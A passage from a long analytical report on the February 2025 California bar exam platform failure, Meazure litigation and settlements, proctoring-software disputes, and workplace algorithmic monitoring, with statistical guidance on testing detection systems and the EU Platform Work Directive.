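The State Bar expected the fund that pays for its exams to run out by 2026. In May 2024 it estimated that the two 2025 exams would cost about $8.4 million in person but $4.4 million if candidates could choose to test remotely. The California State Auditor found in a July 2026 report on the exam that the State Bar did not make this estimate until it was close to signing contracts.

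The State Bar never wrote down its requirements for the exam platform or its criteria for comparing vendors. It considered three other companies, but one withdrew and it ruled out the other two over security and capacity. Staff then justified choosing Meazure with a 2021 vendor analysis for a different exam. The auditor thought this made little difference, since no other viable candidate was left. But having only one candidate and a fixed exam date put the State Bar in a weak position to demand proof from Meazure.

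In August 2024, State Bar staff and representatives of the state Supreme Court tried the platform, and it disconnected one of them when she tried to copy and paste. The State Bar later took Meazure's word that it had corrected the problems, and told the court so. Meazure also told the Committee of Bar Examiners that it had once administered 25,000 exams over two days without any issues and had thousands of proctors available. A State Bar manager told the auditor that staff have to rely to some extent on a vendor's assurances about its servers. That is reasonable for details of a system's design, but a customer can test whether a platform works when thousands of people log in at once.

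### The pretest and the exam

On November 8 and 9, 2024, the State Bar tried out 49 new multiple-choice questions on Meazure's platform. It had agreed to pay $151,500 for this pretest (California State Auditor, 2026). About 4,000 people took part, and the State Bar received roughly 200 emails about freezes, error messages and other problems. Eleven law school deans wrote that Meazure's servers seemed to have too little bandwidth.

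Meazure blamed the participants' computers and lack of preparation. The State Bar looked at data from individual sessions, which seemed to support this explanation, although at least two participants said they had checked beforehand that their computers met the requirements. The session data may be misleading, because an overloaded server can look like a separate fault on each person's computer.

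The State Bar signed the $1.79 million agreement for the February exam on November 27, almost three weeks after the pretest. It could have made the agreement conditional on a successful second pretest, but the deadline for ordering the usual national questions, which candidates can't answer remotely, had passed on November 1. If Meazure had failed a second pretest, the State Bar would have had no established source of questions for an ordinary exam.

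Instead, Meazure raised its computer requirements, and remote candidates had to complete a mock exam in January, which about 99 percent did. The mock exam could identify unsuitable laptops, but the State Bar didn't separately test Meazure's servers after the pretest.

About 4,200 people took the bar exam in February 2025. In a survey afterward, 53 percent of respondents reported crashes, 57 percent freezes and 44 percent error messages. People who had trouble were probably more likely to respond, but even if no one who skipped the survey had a crash, about a third of all test takers did. More than two thirds of respondents said copy and paste, which had also failed in August, didn't work.

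Meazure told the State Bar that a crash at its server provider, Amazon Web Services, had contributed to the problems. The State Bar checked Amazon's public status page and found no report of an outage, and said Meazure had provided no evidence of one.

### Platform failures and surveillance errors

Test takers also had problems with Meazure's proctors. Participants in the pretest complained that proctors arrived up to three hours late, misunderstood the rules or caused exams to end early. In the mock exam, a proctor told someone registered for the remote test that they couldn't take it in their home office. After the February exam, nearly 1,100 of about 2,500 survey respondents said their proctor seemed untrained, and many reported inconsistent rules about what they could have with them.

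A proctor who enforces the wrong rule can produce a false accusation, so these complaints resemble the errors in earlier cases more than the crashes do. But the auditor gives no figures for flags, misconduct notices or upheld violations in February 2025, so the exam can't show whether Meazure's proctors identified cheating more accurately than the software California used in 2020.

Crashes are also much easier to prove than false flags. The candidate notices a crash at once, and the customer can count failed sessions. A candidate may never learn about a false flag, and the customer can't count false flags without knowing which candidates were honest. A licensing body can therefore hold a vendor to a promise about reliability much more easily than to one about detecting cheaters.

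### Higher pass rates and higher costs

The State Bar's testing consultant estimated that 36 percent of candidates would have passed without any adjustments. Four adjustments raised the pass rate to 65.3 percent, almost double the rate in recent February exams:

| Adjustment | Increase in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Lower passing score, and estimated scores for missing answers | 22 points |
| Higher of two essay gradings instead of the average | 5.4 points |
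| Essay score in place of a lower score on the practical exercise | 1.9 points |

Most of the first increase must have come from the lower passing score. Only 9 percent of candidates received estimated scores for missing multiple-choice answers and about 1 percent for missing written ones, so the estimates could have raised the pass rate by at most 10 percentage points.

These changes helped people whose computers had failed, but also people who had no trouble. Nobody can tell which of the additional candidates would have passed a working exam. Since the bar exam is supposed to protect the public from incompetent lawyers, the failure may have affected future clients as well as the candidates.

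The exam didn't save money either. It cost at least $5.1 million, while the State Bar had spent an average of $7.7 million a year on two exams from 2022 to 2024, or about $3.85 million per exam. The State Bar also lost at least $4 million in revenue to refunds and fee waivers.

### The fraud claims and Meazure's defense

The State Bar of California sued Meazure on May 5, 2025, for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. According to the State Bar, the company had promised that its systems would be available 99.982 percent of the time, could handle 25,000 people at once and would respond to problems in about a minute. That availability would allow about eight seconds of downtime over 12 hours of testing.

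In March 2026 the State Bar of California expanded its complaint after obtaining Meazure's internal documents. It said the documents showed employees questioning whether the company could handle the exam while Meazure assured the State Bar that it could. The State Bar also accused Meazure of hiding information about what had gone wrong in the pretest and the mock exam. The Daily Journal's *Bar exam vendor renews challenge to fraud claims* (2026) reports new allegations that Meazure withheld login data from the pretest and, in Meazure's summary of the allegations, that people inside the company believed the platform was "fragile and likely to fail."

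If the State Bar described the documents accurately, they are serious evidence that Meazure knew about the risk. But the State Bar chose which passages to cite, and it had to black out those that Meazure considered confidential. Nor does an employee's worry about a platform prove that the people who made the promises knew they were false.

Meazure argued that the case was about a contract, not fraud, and that the State Bar was trying to shift the blame for its own mismanagement. It said the State Bar couldn't rely on earlier statements about capacity because the contract disclaimed any promises it didn't contain. It also called some of those statements "puffing," the legal term for sales talk too vague for anyone to take as fact. That label is hard to accept for a figure like 25,000 simultaneous test takers, but easier to accept for a general assurance that a company can do the job.

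The distinction between fraud and breach of contract also affected how much Meazure might have to pay. Meazure said the contract limited its liability to $5 million a year. California law generally doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud, so proving fraud could lead to a larger award, including punitive damages. A judge was due to hear Meazure's arguments against the fraud claims in February 2027, with a trial in May.

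### A settlement without findings

The two sides settled on July 13, 2026, four days after the audit appeared. Meazure agreed to pay $5.25 million and give up an unpaid invoice of $1.36 million. The cash roughly equals the auditor's highest estimate of revenue lost to refunds and fee waivers, $5.2 million, so it leaves little for the extra cost of the exam or the State Bar's legal fees.

The settlement ended the suit without a court deciding whether Meazure had misled the State Bar or committed fraud. Meazure denied wrongdoing and said it settled to avoid "the time, expense, and distraction of protracted litigation," as quoted in the Daily Journal's *State Bar settles suit against Meazure Learning over exam snafu* (2026). The State Bar also had a reason to avoid a trial, because it would have had to defend its own decisions in court just after an auditor had criticized them.

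The State Bar of California's *General Release and Settlement Agreement* also limits what anyone else can learn. The State Bar had said it would challenge the secrecy of Meazure's internal documents, and a hearing on the sealed passages was due in August, but it agreed to keep the documents confidential. It also promised not to help other people pursue claims against Meazure over the exam unless the law requires it, for example in response to a subpoena.

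Meazure had to give the State Bar the exam videos, candidates' answers, proctors' comments and chats, and technical support tickets. It then had to make reasonable efforts to delete its own copies. The list doesn't include server logs, which an engineer would probably need to work out why the platform crashed.

### What the examinees received

Test takers began suing Meazure in February 2025, the month of the exam, and a federal judge later combined three class actions. The State Bar had a contract with Meazure, but according to Sauder Schelkopf (2025), a law firm representing the test takers, Meazure argued that it had no contract with them because they had paid their fees to the State Bar. It also argued that its software was an "intangible item" outside California's consumer protection law.

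The case went to mediation, and in August 2026 the lawyers told the court they had reached a preliminary settlement. Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam* reports that Meazure would pay $1.35 million and complete quality checks before proctoring future bar exams. The deal required a judge's approval. An equal split would give each test taker about $320 before lawyers' fees, very little for someone who lost a job offer. The quality checks may be worth more to future candidates, depending on what they cover and who sees the results.

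Examinees got more from the State Bar and the California Supreme Court than from the lawsuits. Besides the scoring changes, refunds and waivers, the court allowed some first-time candidates who had failed or withdrawn to practice under a supervising lawyer, according to *California State Bar Files Lawsuit Against ProctorU for February Bar Exam Failures* (Wood, 2025). Seventy-eight people with the most severe problems took a full or partial makeup exam.

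### Proctorio and its critics

Outsiders can also examine a vendor's product, but they may face legal claims if they publish its material. Ian Linkletter worked with learning technology at the University of British Columbia, which used Proctorio. In August 2020 he criticized the software on Twitter and posted links to the company's training videos for instructors. The videos were unlisted on YouTube, so only people with the links could watch them.

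Proctorio sued him for copyright infringement and breach of confidence, and quickly obtained a temporary order against sharing the material. It argued that it had made the videos for instructors, and that revealing how the software worked could help students evade it and competitors copy it. The concern about evasion is reasonable, since a student who knows which movements produce a flag can avoid them. But secrecy makes it harder for students to judge whether the software treats them fairly.

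Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under a British Columbia law that protects people from lawsuits over speech on matters of public interest. A judge refused in March 2022, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld that decision in April 2023, so the suit could continue toward trial. Neither court decided that Linkletter had broken the law. By the April 2023 decision, he had been defending the suit for more than two and a half years, which could discourage other university employees from publishing similar criticism.

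Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, looked at the code of Proctorio's browser extension and posted excerpts to support his criticism of it. Proctorio sent Twitter takedown notices under US copyright law, and Twitter removed several of his posts but later restored them. Platforms have a strong incentive to comply with such notices because prompt removal protects them from liability, so criticism can disappear before a judge has considered whether it was lawful.

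With EFF's help, Johnson sued Proctorio in April 2021. He argued that quoting short excerpts for criticism was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that the company had misused the takedown process. Proctorio filed counterclaims. Copyright protects code even when users can read it on their own computers, so Proctorio had a legitimate interest in preventing wholesale copying, but that is a weaker argument against short excerpts in a critical post. They settled in March 2022 and dropped their claims, so the court never ruled on fair use.

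Researchers don't necessarily need a vendor's code or training videos to measure its software's error rates. The Twente team measured error rates by staging an exam. A vendor could keep its detection methods confidential while letting customers run such tests and publish the results.

### Complaints to regulators

In December 2020 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group in Washington, filed a consumer protection complaint with the attorney general of the District of Columbia. The group accused Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock of collecting more personal data than they needed and using opaque software to judge students. The complaint does not appear to have led to a public enforcement case against any of the five companies.

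Six US senators wrote to ExamSoft, ProctorU and Proctorio that month and received mostly assurances in reply. A letter can't compel a company to hand over test results, though it can get the company to state its position in public.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices and has acted against companies that sell other kinds of detection software. In November 2024, it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons at school entrances without flagging harmless objects. The settlement required Evolv to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

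In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission challenged Workado's claim that its software could identify AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. According to the commission, independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general text. The order required Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claims. A proctoring company that advertised a detection rate without adequate tests could face a similar case. Vague promises to "protect exam integrity" are safer for the company because they contain no figure that a regulator could disprove.

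Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures* reports that the American Bar Association's policymaking body urged more oversight of bar exams after the technical failures. The association can't impose this on the states, so licensing bodies still depend heavily on the terms of their contracts.

### Who can check a vendor's claims

The auditor and the State Bar each had only part of the evidence about the California exam. The auditor could examine the State Bar's records but did not audit Meazure or interview its employees. The State Bar saw some of Meazure's internal documents only after suing, and then agreed to keep them confidential. It had also asked for a court-ordered audit because Meazure was avoiding its questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Sues Exam Vendor ProctorU Over February Crash* (2025).

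A customer has the most power to demand evidence before it signs. The dispute shows which contract terms matter most, and each has an equivalent for software that flags suspicious behavior:

| Contract term | In the Meazure dispute | For automated proctoring |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A promise of 99.982% availability, but no benchmarks for judging the pretest | Maximum false positive rate and minimum sensitivity, tested on known cases |
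| Earlier promises | Meazure cited a clause disclaiming them | Written into the contract if the buyer relies on them |
| Liability | Meazure cited a limit of $5 million a year | A stated responsibility for the costs of wrongful accusations |
| Audit and data | The State Bar sought a court-ordered audit | Access to flags, settings and reviewers' decisions by a fixed deadline |
| Payment | The State Bar withheld about $1.4 million | Full payment only after the system passes its tests |

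An audit right is of little use if the contract doesn't specify the data. To calculate how often flags are right, a university needs the number of sessions, every flag, the settings used and the final decision in each case. To measure what the software misses, it also needs permission to plant test-takers who cheat on purpose. To compare groups, it needs to link the results to its own student records. It also needs the right to publish, because otherwise each new customer has to repeat the same tests.

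Vendors may object that tests cost money and that a published detection rate could help cheaters. A large customer such as a state bar can share the cost with other states that use the same product. A contract can keep the details of a test secret while letting the customer publish the error rates.

The State Bar has since adopted a system for scoring prospective vendors on performance under heavy use, technical support, data security and past problems. These criteria address what went wrong in February 2025. The audit's summary of the criteria doesn't include how often a vendor's flags are correct, which was the main problem in October 2020.

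Even a well-written contract may not help the person flagged. Meazure argued against the examinees that its contract was with the State Bar, and university students usually aren't parties to the vendor's contract either. A university or licensing body could change this with a contract that requires the vendor to give flagged people the recording and an explanation of the flag, and that states that those people can enforce the requirement themselves.

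## Monitoring workers, job applicants and drivers: which findings carry over

Employers also use software to judge people from indirect signals, and workers who object may have to give up the job. The error rates researchers measured for exam software don't apply in a warehouse or a taxi, where the software looks for different things. But some causes of error are the same, so some remedies should be too.

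### Scanners, call centers and office computers

Workers in Amazon's large French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they store, remove or pack. The company uses the scans to measure each person's quality, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates EU privacy regulators. France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million in December 2023 over this system and other privacy failings. Two years later the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million and accepted three measures that the CNIL had considered unlawful.

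PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* describes the three measures. "Stow machine gun" registers when a worker scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while shelving them, which may mean one went to the wrong place. "Idle time" registers when a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes. "Latency time" covers scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks.

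A supervisor can check a rapid scan by looking at the shelf. Amazon could therefore work out how often this signal is right, whereas a university usually can't find out whether a flagged student cheated. Idle time is harder to check. A worker who hasn't scanned anything for ten minutes may be resting, clearing a blocked aisle or helping a colleague, and a manager who sees the figure weeks later may be unable to tell which. The court accepted the measure partly because it excludes shorter pauses and legally required breaks. Those exclusions limit the intrusion but don't show how many of the longer gaps were idleness.

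The court did find it unlawful to keep every measure for 31 days, because Amazon hadn't shown that purposes such as reassignment, advice and performance evaluation required it. Early deletion protects most workers, but someone accused of idling may need the record to defend themselves. An employer should therefore keep disputed data until the dispute is over.

*Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers a wider range of jobs. GAO interviewed people at 11 research, advocacy and trade organizations and reviewed 122 studies. Seven of the organizations said productivity targets can be flawed, for example when the employer bases them on a group with too few older, female or disabled workers. Four said some tools miss parts of a job, such as reading or helping others. Tone-recognition software in call centers can mark workers down for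 not sounding cheerful when cheerfulness would be inappropriate, and it can misjudge people with accents. Two of the studies found that some tools could assess Black workers inaccurately.

Much of this resembles the evidence about students. One researcher told GAO that older workers who need breaks for their health may skip them to avoid looking unproductive, much as disabled students forced themselves to sit still. Three organizations said some employers believe the tools don't make mistakes. But most of GAO's evidence on errors comes from interviews about what can go wrong, so it can't show how often the tools misjudge people. Complaint records can't show this either, because the federal agencies that investigate complaints don't track which ones involve digital surveillance.

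Some workplace monitoring helps the person being monitored. GAO cites a study in which sensors in a steering wheel could detect sleepiness and signs of heart trouble. GAO's *Why do I feel somebody's watching me* mentions panic buttons that let hotel housekeepers alert security if a guest threatens them. These tools work without inferring whether anyone has broken a rule. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) describes possible gains in productivity and safety from performance monitoring in general, along with more stress and lower job satisfaction.

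### HireVue and the video interview

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. Earlier versions analyzed applicants' facial expressions as well as their words to predict how well they would do the job. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which later filed the complaint against five proctoring companies, asked the Federal Trade Commission to act. EPIC's *In re HireVue* accuses the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue said it had done nothing illegal, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021).

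HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020, saying that better language analysis had made it largely unnecessary. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, gave another reason in a news report in the AI Incident Database: facial analysis had added some value for customers but "wasn't worth the concern." An article that Low (2021) reposted on a blog points out that older assessments would keep using facial characteristics at least into 2021, so some applicants were still assessed this way after the change.

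The withdrawal shows that a vendor can sell an intrusive measurement for years and then conclude that customers hardly need it, though it doesn't prove that facial analysis was inaccurate. An employer could have asked at the start how much facial analysis improved the predictions.

HireVue also published an audit by a firm that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded, and quoted its conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." According to the article reposted by Low, HireVue mischaracterized the audit, which covered a single assessment for early-career applicants. HireVue also builds custom assessments for particular employers, and an audit of one assessment can't establish that the others are fair. Fairness between groups also doesn't show that a score predicts job performance, since software that scored people at random would treat every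 group alike.

Exam software looks for cheating, which may be rare, while hiring software looks for people who could do a job well, who usually aren't. The applicants most harmed are the good ones who get low scores. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants would do well, and the software passes 60 percent of them and 40 percent of the rest. It would pass 180 good applicants and 280 others. Of those who passed, 39 percent would do well, compared with 30 percent of all applicants, so the employer would benefit. But the software would also reject 120 people who would have done the job well.

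The employer would never learn about those 120, because it sees only the work of people it hires. To test the software fairly, the employer could score applicants with it for a year, hire in its usual way without using the scores, and then compare the scores with the new employees' performance. This test would still leave out people whom the usual method rejects, but the software's scores wouldn't have affected who was included.

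### Drivers: automatic suspensions and cameras

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud if they appeared to have taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. Drivers could also lose their accounts because of low customer ratings.

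The system suspended these drivers immediately, and they lost their Uber income while suspended, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention." The case began with a complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

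Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which the Dutch authority disputes. It also said that low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. The authority fined Uber for how it made decisions and what it failed to tell drivers, so the fine doesn't show how many of the suspended drivers had committed fraud.

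A reviewer could often have found out whether traffic or a road closure explained a driver's route by comparing the recorded route with that day's conditions. It is much harder to establish whether a driver intended to complete a trip, just as nobody could tell what the student at Broward College was looking at.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives some evidence of how often such decisions are wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Many California bar candidates were flagged but never sent a notice, whereas a deactivated driver loses income even if the company later admits its mistake,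 because the penalty comes before the review.

Other systems point a camera in the cab at the driver and use software to detect signs of sleepiness or distraction, such as closed eyes, a head turned away from the road or a phone in the hand. The system may then sound a warning, send a clip to the employer or both. These signs indicate danger more directly than most exam flags indicate cheating, because a driver whose eyes stay closed for several seconds is at risk whatever the reason. A turned head is more ambiguous, since a careful driver also turns to check a blind spot.

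Drivers are often distracted but rarely fall asleep, and a camera that runs all day has many chances to be wrong. Suppose the software checks each minute of an eight-hour shift and wrongly reports sleepiness in one of every 1,000 minutes when the driver is alert. The chance of at least one false report in a shift would be 1 − 0.999^480, or 38 percent, if errors in different minutes are independent. Over 20 shifts, the driver would get about ten false reports. If the driver really nodded off once during those shifts and the camera detected it, only about one report in 11 would be correct.

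That error rate may be acceptable for an alarm in the cab, which briefly annoys an alert driver and could save a sleepy one's life, but it would be unacceptable for a system that disciplines the drivers with the most reports. The Louisville study and later research on gaze estimation also give reason to check whether such cameras work equally well for drivers with darker skin. Neither involved vehicles, and some vehicle cameras use infrared light, which may reduce the problem, so finding out would require testing the cameras in a cab at night and in bright sun.

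### What is similar and what isn't

| Use | Signal | What it stands for | Possible consequence | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Eyes or face turned away | Cheating | Misconduct case | Often impossible |
| Warehouse | Two scans within 1.25 seconds | Misplaced item | Correction or advice | Look at the shelf |
| Warehouse | No scan for over ten minutes | Not working | Poor evaluation | Ask at the time |
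| Ride-hailing | Longer route than expected | Fraud | Suspended account | Compare with traffic records |
| Video interview | Words, formerly also facial expressions | Future performance | Rejection | Only for people hired |
| Driver camera | Closed eyes or turned head | Sleepiness or distraction | Warning or discipline | Watch the clip |

The lesson about base rates applies wherever violations are rare, as theft and fraud probably are in most workplaces. The lesson about consent applies even more widely. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouses, cites research finding that algorithmic monitoring works especially well on people with few other job options. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

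Employers can often learn from outcomes that universities never see. A company can find out whether a missing parcel turns up, and it can count crashes among vehicles with and without cameras. But a flag can be correct even when no harm follows, since most drivers who look away for a moment don't crash. To estimate what the software misses, the company also has to check some cases that weren't flagged, for example by inspecting a random sample of shelves.

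Continuous observation gives a reviewer more context than a single exam does. Someone who has worked normally for months probably has a reason for one slow day. But comparing workers with their own past records can hurt someone who has become ill or pregnant, because the software will treat a lasting change as a decline in performance.

Workers may also have a union, which can bargain over monitoring before it starts. The University of Amsterdam's student council, by contrast, had to go to court over proctoring, and it lost. A union can also keep a case going after the person who complained has left, while American students have lost their claims by graduating. But an employer has a stronger reason to observe paid work than a university has to look around a student's bedroom. The arguments that persuaded the judge in the Cleveland State case would therefore be weaker in a warehouse, though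 not necessarily for someone who works from home.

### How to test a system before using it

A buyer needs known violations to estimate sensitivity. The usual formula for the number of cases is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For a sensitivity near 50 percent and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 cases. A rate of 50 percent requires the most cases for a given margin, so 96 is enough for a buyer who doesn't know the software's sensitivity. With six cheaters, as at Twente, the margin would be about 40 points.

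| Rate to estimate | Expected value | Margin | Known cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 10 points | 96 violations |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 5 points | 384 violations |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 5 points | 138 violations |
| False positive rate | 5% | 2 points | 456 honest cases |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.5 points | 1,521 honest cases |

These numbers assume the cases are independent. If 12 people each stage eight violations, the test has 96 attempts, but each person will tend to repeat the same methods. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *r* is how closely one person's results resemble each other. With *m* = 8 and *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 2.4. The 96 attempts give as much information as 40 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to about 15.

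The honest cases should include people whose behavior is unusual. Twente's test partly did this by including nervous students. A test of proctoring software should also include students who use screen magnifiers, stim or take approved breaks, and a test of warehouse software should include people who stop scanning to help a colleague. A ride-hailing company could test its software by hiring some drivers to inflate fares and others to take detours around real roadworks. The buyer should report error rates separately for honest people with unusual behavior, because a combined rate would be misleading if they made up half of the test but only 5 percent of real users.

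Testers also need to report error rates by race, sex, age and disability, which requires a larger sample. To estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points for each of four groups, they need 96 violations per group, or 384 in all. If the software wrongly flags 10 percent of one group and 5 percent of another, they need about 430 honest cases from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

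Some violations are too dangerous to stage. Nobody should test a driver-monitoring camera by asking tired people to drive on a public road, but a simulator or a closed track would work. Staging doesn't suit hiring software at all, because an actor can't simulate how well someone will do a job two years from now. The employer has to wait and compare the software's scores with real performance.

The test should cover the reviewers as well as the software, since Duolingo's proctors rejected more fake alerts after the company changed its guidelines. Buyers should repeat the test after any significant update to the software, settings or instructions. They can save money by running the new version on recordings kept from the original test, as long as the vendor never gets the recordings and so can't tune its product to them.

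### What a fair challenge requires

Even a well-tested system will flag some innocent people. A person who wants to contest a flag needs to know about it, see the evidence and reach a reviewer who can change the decision before the harm is done. Many flagged students and bar candidates lacked at least one of these.

The European Union has written most of these safeguards into a law for people who find work through apps. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that use automated systems to organize paid work. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. The table shows how they would apply to a driver whom software suspects of taking detours:

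| Safeguard | What the driver gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The system's main criteria by the first working day, and written reasons by the day a suspension begins | A warning before the suspension |
| Evidence | A contact person to discuss the facts, and a substantiated written reply | An automatic right to see the underlying data |
| Reviewer | A person must decide on any suspension, and the staff who oversee the system must have the power to override it | A different person for the review |
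| Deadline | A reply within two weeks of asking for a review | A faster reply for someone without income |
| No penalty for challenging | Protection from retaliation | A pause in the suspension during the review |

The directive also protects the overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. A reviewer who fears the employer has a reason to uphold its software's decisions. In a court dispute, a judge can order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information. Robin Pocornie had no comparable access to evidence in Amsterdam, where the university chose what to submit.

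The directive's most serious gap is that it doesn't pause a suspension while the driver waits for a reply to a complaint. It prohibits adverse consequences that result from a complaint, so a platform probably couldn't copy the State Bar of California's plan to withhold the scores of people who contested a finding. But the original suspension doesn't result from the complaint, so this rule doesn't stop it. Suppose a platform suspends 100 drivers, each waits two weeks for a reply, and the platform clears 45 of them. Those 45 drivers would lose a combined 90 weeks of income.

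The platform must correct a decision that violated the driver's rights, or offer compensation if it can't. The correction is due within two weeks of the decision, but the reply to a driver's request for a review is due within two weeks of the request. A driver who takes five days to ask might therefore not get an answer until after the correction deadline.

A better rule would let people keep working until the review is over. Where that would be dangerous, as with a driver who seems to be falling asleep, the company could suspend them with pay and decide within a day or two. Having to pay them during the review would give the company a reason to finish it quickly. A university could similarly release a provisional grade while it reviews a student's case. Time limits for the accused person should start only when they receive the evidence.

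The directive also bars platforms from collecting data when someone isn't working or offering to work, reading private conversations, or using personal data to predict whether someone will join a union. They also can't process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or infer the worker's health. These last two bans might cover cameras that detect sleepy drivers, because sleepiness could count as a psychological state or a health matter, and the article contains no exception for safety.

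### Where the directive stands after its deadline

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that four had done so. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the law. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

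On the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, a vice-president of the European Commission, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively," according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a law on whistleblowers. But until a country passes its own law, workers there, including drivers whose accounts are suspended, generally can't enforce a directive against a private company.

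They still have the GDPR, which was the basis for the Uber fine. But a platform could get around the limits on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each suspension with a click. The directive's requirements for training, authority and written reasons are meant to prevent that, but it is too early to tell whether they do.

The directive doesn't cover students, and it probably doesn't cover most warehouse or office employees, because their employers aren't platforms in the legal sense. Its right to a review also excludes people whom a separate EU regulation treats as business users of a platform, a group that may include some self-employed people.

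### Who answers for the vendor's claims

Uber and Amazon run their software on their own workers, so they can't blame a client for how it works, as a proctoring vendor can blame a university or a state bar. When something goes wrong, workers and regulators know whom to hold responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign in hiring. HireVue, which sells hiring software, had more than 700 customers in 2021, and an applicant rejected by one of them may not know whether the employer or HireVue chose the criteria.

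Published error rates would help in both situations. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions, including effects on equal treatment, at least every two years. Workers' representatives receive the results, and workers and regulators can ask for them. But platforms don't have to publish anything, and the directive doesn't require sensitivity or false positive rates, so a company could describe its suspensions in detail without testing how many were mistaken.

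The directive's version of an audit right is stronger. Before a platform introduces or substantially changes an automated system, it must inform and consult workers' representatives, who can choose an expert to help them. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Universities could offer student representatives the same help. An expert the students chose might have asked for false positive rates by skin tone before the first exam, and might have been more credible than an auditor hired by the vendor.

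Vendors should also be liable for what they advertise. EPIC's complaint cites the American rule that a claim is deceptive if the company lacks a "reasonable basis" for it. The company needs evidence before it makes the claim, so nobody has to prove that an error harmed a particular person. But a regulator has to choose to enforce the rule, so a buyer should also get the vendor's claims written into the contract.

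Privacy regulators can impose fines for breaking the directive's rules on automated management, up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Those fines go to the state, but workers have a separate right to compensation. Unions can bring cases on their behalf, which would spare each driver the cost of a lawyer.

### Cost, secrecy and deterrence

A large customer could probably afford proper testing, though vendors and employers can object to the expense. A test with 96 staged violations and 456 honest sessions would cost about $55,000 if each of the 552 sessions cost $100 in payments and staff time. That is 3 percent of what the State Bar of California agreed to pay Meazure for the February 2025 exam. The State Bar could even have asked some participants in its pretest to cheat. A small school district or employer couldn't afford this alone, but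 it could use results from a larger customer with the same software and similar settings.

The objection that openness helps people evade the system is stronger. Amazon's ten-minute threshold for idle time is now public, and a worker could avoid it by scanning something every nine minutes. GAO describes workers who jiggled a computer mouse to meet arbitrary targets. But those workers didn't need to see the code. People who are monitored every day will usually work out what the software responds to, so secrecy mainly protects the system from newcomers and outside critics. A vendor can keep its exact thresholds confidential and still publish how many violations it catches and how many innocent people it flags. Its testers should include people who know how the software works, because some real violators will too.

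Monitoring may also deter misconduct even when its flags are unreliable, and the experiments on exam scores are consistent with some deterrence. Deterrence can justify the monitoring, but not punishing people on the basis of unreliable flags. An employer could discourage theft by announcing random checks of bags or stock records, without scoring anyone's behavior. A university could record an exam and review the recording only if there is other evidence of cheating.

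Deterrence also needs testing. An employer could introduce monitoring at randomly chosen sites first and compare thefts, crashes or errors there with those at sites not yet monitored. It should measure those outcomes directly, since a fall in the number of flags may mean only that people have learned to avoid being flagged.
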